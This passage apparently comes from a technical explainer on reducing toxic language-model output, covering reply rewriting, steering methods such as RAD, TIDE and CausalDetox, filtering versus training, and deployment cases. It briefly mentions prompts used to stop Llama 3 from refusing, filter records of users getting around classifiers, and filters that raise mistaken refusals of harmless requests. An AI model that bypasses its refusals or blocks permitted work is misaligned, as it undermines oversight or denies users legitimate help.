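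In the main test, 117 of the 120 rewritten replies passed this check, and people judged all 117 harmless and relevant. This raised usefulness from 85.7% to 95.0%. Most of the gain came from correcting the filter's false alarms, since 104 of the flagged replies were already harmless. Rewriting couldn't further reduce exposure to harmful replies, because the filter had never flagged the 30 that remained.

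The replacement text can also be worse than the original. One user wrote that Hindus are less successful because they are unintelligent. The model's reply rejected the claim and explained how education, discrimination and economic opportunity affect success. The filter flagged this reply, and the system replaced it with a short refusal that mentioned its policy on stereotypes. Both versions count as useful, so the scores don't reflect the lost explanation. Some rewritten replies about self-harm also left out crisis-line information.

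Choosing a method and rewriting took 0.47 seconds on average in the main test and 1.6 seconds in the ToxicChat test. When language models made the decisions instead of small classifiers, the average in the main test rose to 13.8 seconds. These times exclude generating the original reply and running the filter's checks. Each check took one to two seconds on average with the Azure service, mostly because of the network. Fewer than one request in ten needed a rewrite, but every reply has to wait for the first check unless the operator is willing to delete replies after users have seen them.

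### Steering the model while it writes

Instead of repairing a finished reply, developers can change how the model chooses its words. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), which Deng and Raffel introduced in 2023, uses a second model to score how harmless the text would be after each likely next token. It then changes the token's logit z to

z + βr

where r is the score and β is the strength. If β is 50 and an insult scores 0.1 lower than a polite word, the insult's logit drops by 5 relative to the polite word's. This makes the insult about 150 times less likely by comparison. Developers can also combine RAD with training, as Coalson and colleagues did with IF-GUIDE.

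*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compared RAD with several other methods, including the paper's own, TIDE (Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings). The others included GeDi and DExperts, which adjust token probabilities with the help of other models, and DeStein and Toxification Reversal, which shift the main model's activations. In the comparison, GPT-2 large generated three continuations for each of 1,199 difficult prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

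| Method | Highest toxicity, averaged over prompts | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 56.2% | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 0.334 | 32.1% | 6.63 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.209 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 0.134 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| DeStein | 0.116 | 6.2% | 8.72 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.3% | 5.53 |

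The continuations were generated at a low temperature, so the model nearly always chose its most probable token. This puts methods that make small changes to token probabilities at a disadvantage, because the most probable token often stays the same. DExperts and GeDi might therefore do better under the standard sampling procedure, which selects less probable tokens more often.

#### Changing the numbers behind the prompt

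Before processing a prompt, a model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. TIDE changes these numbers slightly but leaves the written prompt unchanged. Each round has four steps, where X is the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) is the toxicity score of the resulting continuation.

1. The model continues the prompt, and Perspective scores the text. If the score is below 0.5, TIDE stops.
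2. TIDE makes N copies of the embeddings, adds different random noise U(i) to each, and scores the continuation that each copy produces.
3. It estimates the direction in which toxicity rises fastest, g = (1/N) Σ [Φ(X + μU(i)) − Φ(X)] U(i) / μ, where μ sets the amount of noise.
4. It moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction, but not too far from the original prompt.

If noise in some direction makes the continuation more toxic, the formula gives that direction a positive weight, and TIDE moves the embeddings in the opposite direction. The method needs no training or access to the model's internal calculations, but it needs to change the embeddings, which most commercial services don't allow.

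TIDE's 0.3% in the table is less impressive than it looks because TIDE keeps trying until Perspective scores the text below 0.5, the same cutoff the table uses to count a continuation as toxic. The fairer comparison is with RAD at nearly the same perplexity, where TIDE's highest toxicity is 0.156 and RAD's is 0.209. TIDE also kept an advantage when Saglam and Kalogerias scored the results with Detoxify, so its advantage did not come only from Perspective's mistakes.

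TIDE needed about three rounds per prompt on GPT-2. With N = 16, the value used for Llama 3.1 8B, each round requires 17 continuations, though they can be generated in parallel. TIDE took up to 9 seconds to produce a 20-token continuation, compared with about 1 second for RAD. It also has to finish and score a continuation before showing it, so it can't stream text as RAD can.

#### Shifting chosen attention heads

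*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) improves on inference-time intervention, the steering method Li and colleagues used on their models trained with 4chan posts. That method chooses attention heads by how well their activations indicate toxicity, but a head's activations can indicate toxicity even if the head does little to cause toxic output.

CausalDetox instead ranks heads by an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency. This is the probability that a text would be toxic with a certain feature and harmless without it. Nobody can observe the same text both ways, so the researchers estimate a lower bound from recorded activations, after adjusting for influences such as topic. They don't claim to have fully identified what causes toxic output. During generation, the program adds to each chosen head's activations

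α σ v

where v is the average difference between the head's activations on harmless and toxic versions of the same sentences, σ is how much the activations vary in that direction, and α is the strength.

The researchers tested four models on three datasets. CausalDetox had a lower Detoxify score than the older method in all 12 combinations, but several of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. For Llama 3 8B on sentences from *ToxiGen*, toxicity was 0.250 without steering, 0.208 with the older method and 0.183 with CausalDetox. Perplexity rose from 13.0 to 19.4 with the older method and stayed at 13.0 with CausalDetox.

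Two people also rated 60 texts from each version of Llama 3 8B. They found 24.0% toxic without steering, 20.3% with the older method and 18.4% with CausalDetox. The last two figures differ by about one text in 60, so the ratings don't establish that the new choice of heads is better.

Stronger steering lowers toxicity further but soon damages fluency. These results are for Llama 3 8B on ParaDetox, and GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a three-point scale.

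| Heads shifted | Strength α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

The change can be even more abrupt. In Mistral 7B, with 18 heads shifted, raising the strength from 2 to 5 increased perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8. A developer therefore has to find a safe setting for each model.

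Adding a fixed shift to a few activations takes little computation. A second version of CausalDetox computes a new shift for each request from similar examples, which lowered Llama's toxicity on the *ToxiGen* sentences from 0.183 to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. It also has to search for those examples every time, and the researchers warn that this could make it too slow for busy services. The fixed shift is therefore probably the better choice for most uses.

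Some steering methods barely reduce toxicity. In *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025) mixed the final activations of a small model trained on safe text into those of four larger models. On a scale from 0 to 100, toxicity fell from 41.9 to 38.6 in the best case and from 46.18 to 46.17 in the worst.

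## Choosing between training and filtering, and combining them

A developer who can both train a model and filter its output has to decide how much to rely on each. Mathematically, both approaches multiply the probability of every possible reply by some factor, then rescale the results to sum to 1. They differ in the factor they use, in how reliably they achieve the intended result, and in who bears the consequences of their mistakes.

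### How each method changes the probabilities

Training with a reward and a KL penalty aims to multiply a reply's probability by exp(reward/β). A filter that discards flagged replies and makes the model try again multiplies it by 1 or 0:

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) b(y) / Z(x)

Here b(y) is 1 if the reply's toxicity score is below the threshold and 0 otherwise, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The comparison comes from *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022), which gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but can otherwise behave normally.

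In the three-reply example, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 removes only the insult. The other two replies had a combined probability of 0.98, so their new probabilities are the old ones divided by 0.98.

| Reply | Toxicity | Before | Filter at 0.5 | Training, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.918 | 0.971 |
| Curt | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.082 | 0.028 |
| Insulting | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0005 |
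| Average toxicity | | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.028 |

The filter eliminates the insult but makes the curt reply slightly more common, because it treats all replies below the threshold alike. Training makes the curt reply about a third as likely but does not eliminate the insult. Training is therefore better for reducing average toxicity, and the filter is better for preventing the worst replies.

The filter also stays closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.020 compared with 0.043 for training. No other way of removing the insult completely has a lower divergence, because the filter keeps the remaining replies in their original proportions.

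These differences come from the choice of factor, so either method could aim for the other's result. If the reward were −1 for any reply scoring above 0.5 and 0 for the rest, training with a small β would aim for almost exactly the filter's probabilities. A filter could imitate training by accepting polite replies 92% of the time, curt ones 30% and insults 2%, which would take an average of 1.17 attempts per reply. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same equivalence to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents.

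Choosing the right probabilities and reaching them are therefore separate problems. A classifier that misses a coded insult gives both training and filtering the wrong target. In the earlier example, training barely lowered the coded insult's probability, and filtering would raise it slightly, from 0.01 to 0.0102. Even with a perfect classifier, training can stop short of its target because, as Zhao and colleagues found, the model eventually writes too few bad replies to learn from. A filter reaches its target exactly if it can keep generating replies until one passes, but most services allow only a few attempts or show a standard message, which then gets the blocked insult's 2% probability.

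Some harmful output usually survives both training and filtering. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) found in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that harmful output fell as they gave filters more attempts, then levelled off above zero, although they used keywords to decide what was harmful.

### A comparison on the same model

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues compared data filtering, an output filter and the steering method PPLM on the same model, separately and together. The table shows toxicity probability (TP) and expected maximum toxicity (EMT).

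| Set-up | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Strictest data filter | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Strictest data filter and PPLM | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Output filter and PPLM | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
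| Output filter and mildest data filter | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Output filter and strictest data filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| All three, with the strictest data filter | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The output filter was the best single method, and adding the mildest data filter halved its TP on toxic prompts. This is probably the most useful combination in the table, because that data filter barely affected the model's predictions of harmless text. PPLM added little to the strongest combination and was so slow that Welbl and colleagues tested it on 10,000 prompts instead of 100,000.

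The mildest data filter lowered TP only from 0.87 to 0.63 on its own. Resampling may explain why it helped more when combined with the output filter, which allowed four attempts. With a perfect classifier, the output filter would fail only if all four attempts were toxic. If half of a model's continuations of a prompt are toxic, that happens 6% of the time. If training halves the rate to a quarter, it happens 0.4% of the time. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the actual benefit is smaller.

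Human raters found little difference in how grammatical, comprehensible or relevant the texts were. Small differences near the bottom of the table may not reflect real differences in toxicity, since most high Perspective scores after strong detoxification were false alarms. Data filtering was the only training method compared. Newer training methods such as IF-GUIDE can reduce toxicity further, especially when combined with steering.

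### Adding a filter to a safety-trained model

Chat models have had much more safety training than the model in that comparison, so a filter has less to remove. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that toxic output fell to effectively 0% in Meta's safety-trained chat models. That result does not make filters unnecessary, because a different test can expose toxicity that the first one missed. The *ToxiGen* statements used in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* did this for newer Llama chat models.

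*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) measured the effect of adding a filter, Llama Guard 3, to Meta's safety-trained model with 405 billion weights. Llama Guard 3 is a smaller Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to detect 13 kinds of harm, plus abuse of code tools. The table shows the changes on English prompts, relative to the model without the filter.

| What the filter checks | All violations | Hate violations | Refusals of harmless requests |
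|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | −76% | −36% | +95% |
| Replies | −75% | −82% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | −91% | +102% |

For hate, checking replies worked much better than checking requests, probably because a harmless-looking request can still draw a hateful reply. It also caused far fewer mistaken refusals. The hate results may come from as few as 11 test cases, since the three percentages are exactly what 4, 9 and 10 out of 11 would give. The increases in refusals are relative, so +25% could mean a rise from 4% to 5% or from 20% to 25%.

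The filter was less effective in the seven other languages Meta tested. Checking replies removed between 34% of violations (in Italian) and 60% (in German), and mistaken refusals rose by 4% to 14%. Operators can also turn the filter on for only some kinds of harm, so one concerned only about hate could avoid many of the mistaken refusals that the other categories cause.

The 2026 experiments by Hu, Park and colleagues included newer models. Filtering replies reduced the share of requests that led to a visible harmful reply by 35% for GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 together, and by 53% for GPT-5 on ToxicChat. These reductions are smaller than Llama 3's, but the filters, prompts and definitions of harm all differed, so the difference is not evidence that filters help newer models less.

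In their replay of 150,454 requests from a live product, checking both requests and replies would have blocked about 52 more requests than checking replies alone. Roughly 38 of those were harmless, and the extra check would have prevented only about two harmful replies. These numbers come from the published percentages and depend on an automatic grader's labels, but they suggest that most operators of safety-trained chat models should check replies first.

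### Why a filter is worth less after training

Training makes toxic replies rarer, but the filter still wrongly flags about as many clean ones. In the earlier example, a model wrote 1,000 toxic replies in a million, and its filter caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of clean replies, or about 5,000. If training reduced the toxic replies to 100, a filter with the same rates would catch about 90 of them and still wrongly flag about 5,000 clean replies.

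| | Before training | After training, filter catches 90% | After training, filter catches 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic replies written | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Toxic replies blocked | 900 | 90 | 35 |
| Toxic replies shown | 100 | 10 | 65 |
| Clean replies blocked | 4,995 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of blocked replies that are toxic | 15% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The last column covers the possibility that training removes the obvious insults first and leaves subtler ones. The 35% is the filter's catch rate on safety-trained models in the main test by Hu, Park and colleagues. They did not run the same filter on an untrained model, so we can't tell whether training lowered the catch rate.

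Whether to keep the filter depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an operator thinks showing one toxic reply is as bad as blocking 20 clean ones. Before training, the filter prevents as much harm as blocking 18,000 clean replies would cause, and it blocks 4,995 clean replies. After training, it prevents only as much harm as blocking 1,800 would cause, even if it still catches 90% of toxic replies, and it blocks 5,000. The operator would then be better off removing the filter than keeping it at the same threshold.

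After training, the operator can raise the filter's threshold so that it blocks only the replies it rates most likely to be toxic, or rewrite flagged replies instead of blocking them so that false alarms do less harm.

A filter can also help with the next round of training. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, notes that developers use the same kinds of classifier on live text and on training data. Records from a live filter show how people use a system and how they get around its classifiers. They could also supply some of the bad replies that ordinary reinforcement learning seldom encounters. However, someone would have to check the records first, because in the middle column of the table only 1 in 57 blocked replies is toxic. Training on the rest as examples of toxic text would teach the model to avoid harmless language.

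### Practical differences

The methods also differ in cost, in how quickly a developer can change them, and in what happens when other people get the weights.

| Method | Main cost | To change the policy | After release of the weights | Typical failures | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pretraining data | Scoring the data and pretraining | Pretrain again | Copies keep the effect | Poorer understanding of dialects and toxic text, often hidden | Whoever pretrains the model |
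| Changing the pretraining loss | Labelling the data and pretraining | Pretrain again | Copies keep the effect, but users can supply a "bad" label | Less fluent text, or toxic text after the wrong label | Whoever pretrains the model |
| Fine-tuning or preference pairs | Preparing examples and a shorter training run | Fine-tune again | Copies keep the effect, but later fine-tuning can weaken it | Visible refusals and less visible evasions | Anyone who can fine-tune the model |
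| Reward training | Generating and scoring new replies throughout training | Change the reward and train again | Same as for fine-tuning | Bland or evasive replies that score well | Anyone who can train the model and score its replies |
| Steering | Extra computation for every reply | Change a setting or the second model | Users have to add it themselves | Broken or repetitive text if too strong | Anyone who can alter generation |
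| Output filter | A check on every reply | Change the threshold, policy or classifier | Users have to add it themselves | Visible blocks, but unnoticed misses | Anyone who handles the reply before the user sees it |

#### Cost

Training costs a lot at the start, while the cost of filtering grows with use. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds of chip time per token. At that rate, checking a million replies of 300 tokens each would take about 31 hours on one H100, and a service that sends a million replies a day would need that much chip time every day. For a small service, filtering may still be much cheaper than fine-tuning a large model.

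A smaller filter reduces that overhead. Meta shrank Llama Guard 3 by more than 40% by storing its weights less precisely, and the filter's F1 score on English replies fell only from 0.939 to 0.936.

Filters can also cause long delays in systems that search for information before replying. *COMPASS* (2026) tested filters on the queries and documents of such a system and found that they reduced harmful output only a little while making the system take up to 11.6 times as long. The paper proposes a rival training method and did not test a filter on the final reply, so its result is weak evidence about filters in ordinary chatbots.

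#### Changing the policy

An operator can let customers choose a filter's settings. In Slack, a workplace messaging service, administrators can set the content filters for some AI features to "Maximum", "Default" or "None". The default is meant to block hate speech and violent language, among other things, and the maximum setting also targets profiling of employees. The underlying model's safety training applies at every setting, so turning off the filters does not remove all protection.

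A filter's mistakes can also be quick to correct. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered Claude Fable 5's filters, and a less capable model answered instead. Soon afterwards, the same question got a normal answer. An operator could adjust a toxicity filter in the same way.

#### Noticing failures

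A trained model can change the subject without users noticing. Users can tell that a filter has acted if they see a block message, but operators can choose not to show one. Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5's answers worse for some requests about AI development without telling users, but changed the plan after protests.

Developers should count different kinds of refusal separately. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that work with images and text, distinguishes requests that the system blocks from refusals that the model writes. It finds written refusals by searching the first 20 characters of a reply for phrases such as "I cannot". A similar test of a chat model would miss polite evasions, so developers also need to check whether replies answer the question.

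### Three cases

#### An open-weight base model

The developer of an open-weight base model, which anyone can download, should rely mainly on training, because the developer can publish a filter but cannot make people use it. Meta advises companies to deploy Llama 4 with safeguards such as Llama Guard, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026).

A sensible approach is to remove only the most toxic documents from the pretraining data, then fine-tune the model briefly with IF-GUIDE's penalty on toxic tokens, which reduces fluency only slightly at that stage. Training on refusals is less suitable because people use base models to continue text as well as to answer requests. Conditional training is also a poor choice because users could add the "bad" label to get toxic text.

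Before release, the developer should fine-tune a copy on ordinary instructions, as many users will, and test it again. The effect is hard to predict from other models. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5. Those tests covered harmful requests in general, so the developer would need to measure toxic language separately.

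#### A hosted chat assistant

A company that runs its own chat assistant controls both the model's weights and its replies, so it should use training and filtering together. Training should come first, because a model that handles a hostile request well gives the user a better reply than a block message. The company should then filter replies, setting the threshold by testing the trained model on its own traffic. Where the extra delay is acceptable, it should rewrite flagged replies instead of blocking them.

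A filter on requests is worth adding if the company has to keep exposure to harmful content very low, for example in a service for children. If the assistant can also send messages or publish posts, the check has to happen before it acts. Hu, Park and colleagues warn that a filter on the final reply may run too late to prevent such actions.

The model can also review conversations after replying. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a short instruction to assess each conversation. Claude then outputs the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence reason. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

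Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. That rate is too high for automatic blocking, because if one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of the flags would be correct. The method is more useful for choosing which conversations to examine further, and Anthropic says it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The figures cover all kinds of misuse and measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how well the method detects insults.

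#### A moderation tool

Developers building a tool to detect toxic language should start from a model trained on plenty of it, so they should avoid strict data filtering. If they also want the model to generate toxic text less often, they could mask the loss on toxic passages or train on preference pairs, since both methods can also improve the model's ability to recognize toxic language.

The tool also needs labelled examples of toxic replies, which a safety-trained model may refuse to write. To train Llama Guard 3, Meta used prompts that stopped Llama 3 from refusing, then had Llama 3 label the replies. People and models also checked the collected examples. For toxic language, the examples should include insults in several dialects, reclaimed slurs and replies that quote abuse to criticise it.

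A moderation tool that can return only a score or a label such as "toxic" doesn't need an ordinary output filter, because it can't generate insults. If the tool also has to explain its decisions to moderators, it will sometimes need to quote the abuse, and a standard toxicity filter would block many of those explanations.
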